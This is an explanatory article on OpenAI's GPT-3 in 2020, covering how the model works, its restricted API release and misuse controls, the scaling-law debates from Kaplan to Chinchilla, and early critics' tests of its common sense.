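# GPT-3 in 2020 and the muted institutional response before ChatGPT

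## What was GPT-3, and who could use it?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020. The model was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, and it could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories without separate training for any of these tasks. A fairly small group of researchers saw this as strong evidence that bigger models would keep gaining abilities, which might bring dangers. Most governments and most of the public did little about those dangers until after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

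### How a language model works

Training starts with a very large amount of text, which software splits into tokens, often whole short words and otherwise pieces of longer ones. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would have given the right token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody labels the text or writes in any rules of grammar. The model learns things about French or chemistry because they help it predict the next token.

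After training, the parameters stay fixed. A user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, describes a "temperature" setting that controls how the software picks. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones.

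A model like GPT-3 continues text rather than following instructions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives an example. When the researchers entered the opening sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often continued as if it were a tweet, producing a string of replies. To get news articles, they placed three real articles before the headline, so that a fourth article was the natural continuation.

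### What OpenAI built

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 17 billion for the largest earlier model of the same general kind. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture except for a change to how some layers connect tokens to one another. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to check whether performance would keep rising smoothly with size, as earlier work on scaling laws suggested.

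Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, favouring pages that resembled sources it already considered good. GPT-2's training text was 40 gigabytes (Tamkin and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*). OpenAI sampled the better sources more often than their size alone would justify, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

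| Source of text | Share of training mix | Passes through the source | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (web pages collected from links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 (more books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

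The compute, meaning the amount of calculation that training took, follows from two of these numbers. Each token costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the way through the model, and working out how to adjust the parameters roughly triples that, to six. So the total is about

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would have taken tens of days on the same machine. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin put the cost of GPT-3 in the "millions-ish range", which was a lot for one experiment in 2020. OpenAI had meant to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the test questions, but a bug left some in, and Brown and colleagues write that retraining was not feasible because of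 the cost. They instead rescored the model on the uncontaminated questions. Most scores barely changed, and they marked two sets of results with a warning asterisk.

### Learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning: collect thousands of solved examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and train the model further on those. Brown and colleagues skipped this step and described the job in the prompt. Shevlane reproduces a short version of one of their illustrations:

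```
Translate English to French:
sea otter ==> loutre de mer
cheese ==>
```

The first line states the task, the second is a solved example, and the third breaks off where the answer should go. If the model learned enough French in training and the pattern in the prompt is clear enough, the most likely next word is "fromage". Using one solved example, as this prompt does, is called one-shot learning. Few-shot learning, the setting in the paper's title, uses more examples, typically 10 to 100, or as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 can take in at once. Zero-shot learning uses an instruction and no examples. The parameters stay the same in all of these cases, and the examples affect the output only while they are in the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses "in-context learning" as the umbrella term and "prompting" for the craft of writing the input.

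The examples helped, often a lot. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than that of a system other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, which could also search 21 million documents. On a different set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored only 29.9%, against 36.6% for a fine-tuned system, so the method could not always replace fine-tuning.

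Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or only recognises tasks it met in its training text, and they think the answer varies by task. Translation has to come from training, but they also tested the model on invented words. Given one human-written example of the format and the definition of "farduddle" (jumping up and down really fast), GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". When tested on words with stray punctuation between the letters, it recovered 66.9% of them with examples in the prompt. It could rarely solve such puzzles without examples, and it could not reverse the letters of a word at all.

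### From a quiet paper to open sign-up

Another OpenAI employee, "Cameron" in Shevlane's account, said that the company delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months because of "AGI stuff", and then chose to put out "just a really big, dull paper". This is one person's recollection, but it fits the paper, which is long and full of graphs and gives no prominent place to samples of the model's writing, the easiest way to see what it could do.

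The "AGI" in "AGI stuff" stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control over it. According to Shevlane, people concerned with AI safety commonly feared that somebody would build AGI before anyone had worked out how to do so safely. They therefore distinguished progress in what AI systems could do ("capabilities") from progress in safety, and saw an advance in capabilities alone as bad news. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in this field, decided to publish less of its work, partly to avoid accidentally speeding up capabilities. In early 2020, probably no more than a few hundred people in the world worked on AI safety full time.

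OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", as the essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). The company published no blog post about it, and the researchers announced it on their own Twitter accounts.

Two weeks later, on 11 June, the commercial side of OpenAI took the opposite approach and announced the company's first product, an API that let outside programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). The API ran as a private beta, so people had to request access and wait for OpenAI to let them in. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the first two months would be free. Early customers included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. In mid-July, some of the people with access began posting what they had made, including working software that GPT-3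 had written from a plain description, and Google searches for the model peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane finds it ironic that a model whose makers had tried so hard to be boring became one of the most hyped AI systems ever, and thinks the API is the obvious explanation.

On 22 September Microsoft (2020), which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before, announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" in its own notice that day and stressed that nothing would change for users of the API, for which it had already received tens of thousands of applications. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who said the company got "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Other firms could send text to GPT-3 and build on the replies, while Microsoft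 could put the model itself inside its own products. By late 2021, according to Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), it had done so in its Power Apps programming tool and in a new service for business clients.

The waiting list for everyone else lasted about seventeen months, though OpenAI let some developers in during that time. By March 2021 "tens of thousands" of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, according to OpenAI figures repeated in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), developers still needed OpenAI's approval to run an application at full scale, and the rules banned uses including political campaigning, adult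 content, spam and malware.

### Why an API, and what it controlled

AI researchers normally publish their models so that others can download, check and modify them. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead. The sales would pay for research. The model was so large and costly to run that only big companies could have used a downloaded copy. And OpenAI could cut off API users who caused harm, but could never take back a published model.

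Shevlane's interviews suggest that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its large models when more of its staff could try them. People noticed only later that it might be good enough to sell, and that a product would please Microsoft. Safety was also a motive, and Robin described the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". In 2019 OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and released progressively larger versions, but outsiders made their own copies within four to seven months.

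Copying GPT-3 was much harder, and Shevlane's main argument depends on that. Controlling access to a model is pointless if people can download an equivalent elsewhere, and GPT-3 was protected by the amount of compute needed to copy it. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, tried to make a copy and nearly gave up in December 2020 for lack of hardware. A cloud company then offered to supply the chips, but a global shortage delayed them. In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cameron had guessed that this "compute moat" would last a year at best, so it lasted longer than OpenAI's own staff expected. Shevlane adds that OpenAI may not have planned this, and that the protection against misuse may have been a side benefit of its business strategy.

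Because OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 instead of publishing the model, it could decide about each use separately. Developers had to submit an application for review before launching it, and staff sometimes asked for a log-in and tried to misuse it themselves. Automatic filters scanned the text going through GPT-3, which by March 2021 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for any team to read. Usage quotas made it difficult to train a copycat model on GPT-3's output. OpenAI could also revise its decisions after an application launched. In April 2021, its monitoring found that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained that the filter also caught phrases like "8-year-old laptop".

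OpenAI's control over how people used GPT-3 had clear limits. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access to the model, found a doctoral student willing to run his prompts. For two weeks Porr posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not step in, and Porr stopped by his own choice. The text itself broke no rules, as he pointed out to Shevlane; the deception lay in where he had posted it, which OpenAI could not see.

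### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI posts the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | The API opens as a private beta |
| Mid-July 2020 | Early users' demonstrations spread online |
| 22 September 2020 | Microsoft announces its exclusive licence |
| Late 2020 | Several safety researchers leave OpenAI to start what becomes Anthropic |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list |
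| December 2021 | Customers can fine-tune GPT-3 through the API |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI releases its 20-billion-parameter model for anyone to download |
| March 2022 | OpenAI researchers publish a paper on versions of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

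## Why did GPT-3 persuade some researchers that larger models would keep improving?

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, ten OpenAI researchers published a formula for how a language model's error falls as the model grows. All ten went on to work on GPT-3, whose error was close to the formula's estimate. GPT-3 also had abilities that nobody could have predicted from the formula. The researchers GPT-3 persuaded concluded that more computing power would reliably make models better at predicting text, and that this improvement might lead to almost any ability.

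### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They then measured how badly each model predicted text it had not seen. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its size alone was enough to predict its error:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, where α_N ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

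- L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. A model that gives the correct next token a high probability has a low loss, and one that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token.
- N_c is a constant that fits the curve to the measurements. It depends on how the software splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
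- α_N is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows.

An exponent of 0.076 is small, so improvement is slow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, a cut of 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion, the formula gives

(175 / 1.5)^−0.076 ≈ 0.70

or a cut of about 30%, from a loss of 2.3 to one of 1.6. A loss of 2.3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At 1.6 the choice is among five.

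Kaplan and colleagues found laws of the same form for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The design of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The trend for parameters held over a millionfold range and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, though the researchers noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

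The law is a pattern in measurements, and nobody had derived it from a theory of how networks learn, so anyone who relied on it in early 2020 was betting that a straight line on a graph would continue. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, a 2025 paper, still describes the reason for the pattern as unclear.

Kaplan and colleagues also drew practical advice from their curves. They found that the error from too little training shrank quickly as training went on, while the error from having too few parameters shrank slowly. Past a certain point, a laboratory with more compute would therefore do better to train a bigger model than to train the same one for longer. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues cite it as their reason for training very large models on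 fewer tokens than usual. The advice turned out to be wrong, but nobody showed this until two years later.

Brown and colleagues tested the scaling law over another two orders of magnitude of training compute and found only a slight departure from it, if any.

### Why the error does not reveal the abilities

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text reveal little about whether a model can reason. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) gives the example of a model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Any reader will notice the wrong pronoun, but the mistake is a single letter, and such pronouns are rare. Gwern estimates that always getting them right, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. People doing the same prediction task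 have an error of around 0.7 bits per character.

A model can gain a new ability while its loss falls only slightly. Someone who trusted the scaling law in early 2020 could have forecast roughly how well GPT-3 would predict text, but not whether it would be able to add numbers.

### The results that impressed believers

GPT-3 could add and subtract small numbers much more accurately than the next largest version of the model. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions of each type, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", put some solved examples in the prompt and counted only answers that were exactly right. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction.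 It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones.

GPT-3 seems to have calculated its answers to arithmetic problems rather than recalled them from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, though they may have missed some because they looked for only two ways of writing each problem. GPT-3's errors also suggest calculation, because it often failed to carry a one, a mistake people make when they work out a sum.

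On trivia questions and news articles the improvement was more gradual. The trivia scores below are for prompts with several solved examples:

| Parameters | Trivia questions answered correctly | Readers' accuracy at telling the model's news articles from human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 76% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 61% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 62% |
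| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 52% |

For the news test, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from a news website and had each model write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model then saw either the real article or the generated one and judged whether a person or a machine had written it. Readers spotted articles from a deliberately bad model 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. With GPT-3 they were right 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the result was the same for articles of about 500 words. For the most convincing fake, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were right.

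The test measured how plausible an article looked and gave little indication of whether it was true. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it made up the details. Brown and colleagues list factual errors among the clues that can reveal that a machine wrote an article. The trend across model sizes was also uneven, as readers had more trouble identifying articles from the 350-million-parameter model than from the one twice its size.

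GPT-3's result on the LAMBADA test also bore directly on whether scaling was worth the money. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole paragraph. Another group of researchers had noted how little a recent doubling of model size helped on the test, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 86.4% with solved examples in its prompt, 18 points above the previous record. Those examples raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Brown and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern on many tasks, with larger models benefiting more from the same examples.

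GPT-3 still did no better than chance on some tests. It scored 49.4% when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and critics could point to many other failures.

### Gwern's argument

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging known kinds of network is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. A few researchers had believed versions of it for decades. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern began soon after the GPT-3 paper came out and has kept editing since, is the best-known case for it from 2020. It is long and digressive, but the core argument goes roughly like this:

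1. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what the text is about. Early in training, a model picks up letter frequencies, then words, then grammar. The errors that remain come from things like facts, cause and effect, and what the characters in a story want.
2. Networks of a known kind keep getting better at prediction as their parameters, data and compute grow, and this was still true at the size of GPT-3.
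3. With enough varied text, learning a general method beats memorising. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples is another general method, and nobody designed it in.
4. Much larger models are affordable.
5. So, building larger networks of the same kind should keep producing more sophisticated behaviour, and eventually general intelligence, without any further fundamental discovery.

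The first premise describes a model with very low error but doesn't establish that anyone can build one. Gwern acknowledges that there might not be enough text in the world to teach the rarer kinds of reasoning. The networks might also need to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think. Gwern had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, because it felt "too much like a magic trick".

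GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind about the second and third premises. Gwern had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that point with no visible bend. This removed one reason for doubt, but it did not show that the trend would continue all the way to general intelligence, a much longer extrapolation than the one GPT-3 tested.

Gwern also tried to work out what the next step would bring, but made a mistake with the units. The essay gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and GPT-3's as about 1.73, from which Gwern concluded that GPT-3 had halved the error. But the first figure is in bits and the second is in natural units, which are about 1.44 times as large. GPT-2's loss is 2.3 in natural units, so the real drop was about a quarter. The correction helps the argument, because Gwern's own extrapolation was that a thousand times more compute would cut GPT-3's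 loss by a further 28%, which would make the next step at least as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about which abilities would come with it, and "Not that I know of" about whether anyone else knew.

In the essay, Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Gwern considered Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, too focused on near-term uses. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, expected to need new algorithms for each part of intelligence, which it would work out piece by piece with the brain as a guide. Both had more money than OpenAI, but Gwern thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". According to a note dated 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper, nobody had published a comparable model larger than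 the 17-billion-parameter one that predated GPT-3.

### The overhang argument

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, expected firms to react much faster. In July 2020 Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people interested in AI safety. Jones used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have been able to build a transformative AI for some time without realising it. When somebody finally tries, the result is far more capable than anyone expected.

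Jones started from an estimate that the compute for GPT-3 had cost $5 million, almost nothing for a company like Google or Facebook. Jones also thought GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, so these companies now had a reason to spend. Jones predicted projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months". At GPT-3's price, such a project would have cost about $500 million.

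Gwern agreed that firms could afford larger models. GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Gwern guessed that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million.

Commenters on *Are we in an AI overhang?* raised several problems. One reader pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, and asked why it had not already trained such a model if the case was so strong. Gwern replied that Google did not believe in scaling. Another reader noted that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different engineering problem from connecting 500.

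A third objection, which turned out to be the most far-sighted, came from Kaplan's own paper. Its scaling law has a limit at a little under three times the compute used for GPT-3. On this reading, firms could afford a much bigger training run but would soon run short of text to train on.

Some readers worried about the post itself. One called it, in effect, a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. A moderator who featured the post on the forum had considered whether it might encourage reckless scaling and decided it added little risk.

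Nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people with the budgets had proved harder than expected. Jones also concluded that it had been a mistake to assume other people were reacting to GPT-3 in roughly the same way. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people who seemed primed to do so.

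The overhang argument was that firms could pay for much larger models and soon would. Only the second claim proved wrong in those nine months. Gwern's forecast was more accurate over the same period, though according to a later comment under the post, DeepMind and Google Brain had by then "moved enormously towards scaling".

### Was GPT-3 a jump or a continuation?

People who were impressed by GPT-3 disagreed about whether it was a sudden jump or the continuation of a trend. If it was a jump, a dangerous system might also arrive without much warning. If it continued a trend, people could watch the trend and prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, debated this question about AI progress in general in a long written exchange published in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected abrupt advances that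 people could not foresee from earlier trends, while Christiano expected each powerful system to follow one that was only slightly weaker.

GPT-3 provides some evidence for each view. In favour of a jump, it had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model of its kind. On the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of news text, the previous best model without special training had been about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely words. GPT-3 reduced that number to 20.5 in a single step. Answers to arithmetic problems went from mostly wrong to mostly right between its two largest versions. Gwern knew of no one who had made a quantitative prediction that these abilities would appear at this size.

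GPT-3's loss stayed on a curve OpenAI had published beforehand, and its trivia scores rose with each increase in model size. Both results suggested that larger models would keep improving. One commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* thought GPT-3 was not especially strong evidence for scaling, because GPT-2 had already been a shock.

Even the arithmetic result is less clear than it looks. Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steep but steady climb would look like a jump. Their scoring also gave no credit for nearly correct answers, which can make steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden leap. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right only about one time in eight. If its accuracy per digit rises to 93%, it will get the whole answer right 80% of the time.

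GPT-3's prediction error followed a trend. Its size, and therefore its cost, jumped because OpenAI chose to build a much larger model. Some useful abilities appeared suddenly enough to surprise people who knew the trend well. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about safety, because a model's abilities matter more than its prediction error but are harder to forecast.

### The 2022 correction

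Kaplan's advice to put most new compute into bigger models shaped the field for two years. Laboratories trained models of up to 530 billion parameters, nearly all on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that the laboratories' models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

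They used three methods. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, and they fixed the compute and varied the size to find which one gave the lowest loss. They also fitted a formula to the results of both experiments:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will put next. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so if a laboratory keeps enlarging its model on the same text, the third term makes up a growing share of the avoidable error.

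| Estimate | Parameters grow as compute to the power of | Tokens grow as compute to the power of |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

With ten times the compute, then, the model and the text should both grow about 3.2 times. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the third method, challenges the margins of error that Hoffmann's team reported. Those margins do look odd, because the stated range for the parameter exponent of 0.46 runs only from 0.454 to 0.455. The other two methods do not depend on the third method's fit.

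Hoffmann and colleagues trace the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the training software changes the parameters at each step. Laboratories normally lower this rate gradually during training, and the model ends up best if the rate reaches its lowest point just as the text runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the model looked worse than it would have after a run planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. Kaplan's models were also mostly small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows a little more slowly at larger computing budgets.

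To test their result, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. The test is strong evidence for the team's result, though it compares only one pair of large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that even their own rule may give model sizes that are slightly too large.

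By their estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have trained on around 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as it did. The same estimates imply that the best model for the compute OpenAI used would have had about 50 billion parameters and trained on a little over a trillion tokens.

None of this weakened the basic case for scaling, since Chinchilla showed that the same compute could have produced a better model, but it did change what scaling required. Gwern predicted in May 2022 that parameter counts would stop climbing for the time being, while laboratories trained models of the existing sizes properly. Laboratories would also need far more text. OpenAI's entire collection for GPT-3 came to about 500 billion tokens, less than half of what the new rule called for at GPT-3's compute budget.

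## Why were many researchers and critics unconvinced?

Most researchers who worked on language did not draw the same conclusion from GPT-3 as Gwern. Gwern recalls "much scoffing" in May 2020 at the waste of training such a large model for moderately better test scores. The critics were making at least three different claims, though, and people on both sides often ran them together:

- GPT-3 is weak. Anyone with access to the model could check this.
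- Scaling will stop working. Only larger models could test this.
- Scaling is the wrong research priority. This is a judgement about where money and talent should go, and it could be right even if every larger model beat the last one.

### "A disappointing paper"

Within days of the paper's release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning, wrote a critique called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist liked language models and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 was the real discovery because it showed that simply making a transformer bigger leads it to do surprising things, and GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale.

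Nostalgebraist's critique was mainly about few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 did better with one solved example in its prompt than with none, but further examples added little. Nostalgebraist argued that more examples should have taught the model more if it was really learning from the prompt. The arithmetic tests were also puzzling, because their prompts contained 50 solved sums, which a model that already knew addition wouldn't need. If GPT-3 was instead working out from the examples what the plus sign meant, it would have a general reasoning ability, which would be astonishing, but the paper did not claim that. Nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetics" in which the symbols have unusual meanings, because a general reasoner should learn those about as well as ordinary arithmetic.

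Nostalgebraist also pointed to tests where accuracy seemed to have levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned models. These included most of the reading-comprehension tests and the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Nostalgebraist concluded that few-shot learning was not approaching human level, and that in practice people would always prefer fine-tuning.

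Readers on LessWrong disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more general abilities from scaling and that OpenAI had now confirmed the prediction. Another reader had known the argument for scaling but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had since gone from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up.

A commenter called dxu listed eight kinds of test, including arithmetic, on which accuracy had barely changed among the smaller models and then climbed, so a flat curve might come just before a jump. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw mostly noise. OpenAI had trained only one model of each size, so the graphs could not show who was right. It was harder to answer dxu's other complaint, that nostalgebraist had made no specific forecast before seeing the results and that it is easy to call something unsurprising afterwards.

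Matt Brockman later rewrote the prompt for the word-meaning test and closed half of GPT-3's gap on it without any fine-tuning, which showed that part of the poor result had come from the prompt.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. Nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, and wrote that the API's release "blindsided me".

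### Tests of common sense

The best-known tests came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded two AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university. OpenAI did not give them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their prompts. In August 2020 they published a selection of the model's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

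Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 learns how people use words in relation to other words but never learns about the things the words refer to. In one prompt, somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because such phrases often follow passages about sniffing and drinking something doubtful. In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, it had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

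Marcus and Davis expected defenders to blame the prompts, and they tested this themselves. When they rewrote the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Gwern argued that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Marcus and Davis answered that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice, but a much weaker reason to expect little from later models, since better training might reliably bring out knowledge that GPT-3 shows only sometimes.

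*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on the game AI Dungeon, and discarded an uncounted number that got reasonable answers. They also ran most prompts at two settings, which often gave different results. For the dining table prompt, GPT-3's answer at temperature zero involved the saw. Its answer at the other setting was that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The magazine article includes only the answer with the saw.

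Some of the marking was also harsh. One prompt described a diner trying to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued it by having the diner ask to share a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis failed this answer because nobody does that in a restaurant. The tests show that GPT-3 made bizarre mistakes, but not how often it made them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. They dismissed the idea that it was the beginning of general intelligence as "merely uninformed science fiction". Blunt objects in *Imitating Imitation* that their mathematics test targeted a known weakness in calculation.

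Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* (2022) reports that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Some people suspected at the time that OpenAI was correcting published failures one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a nonsense question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once produced inventive answers and now got the same sensible reply every time. Alexander checked for this on the GPT-2 prompts by also asking similar unpublished questions, and found no sign of cheating.

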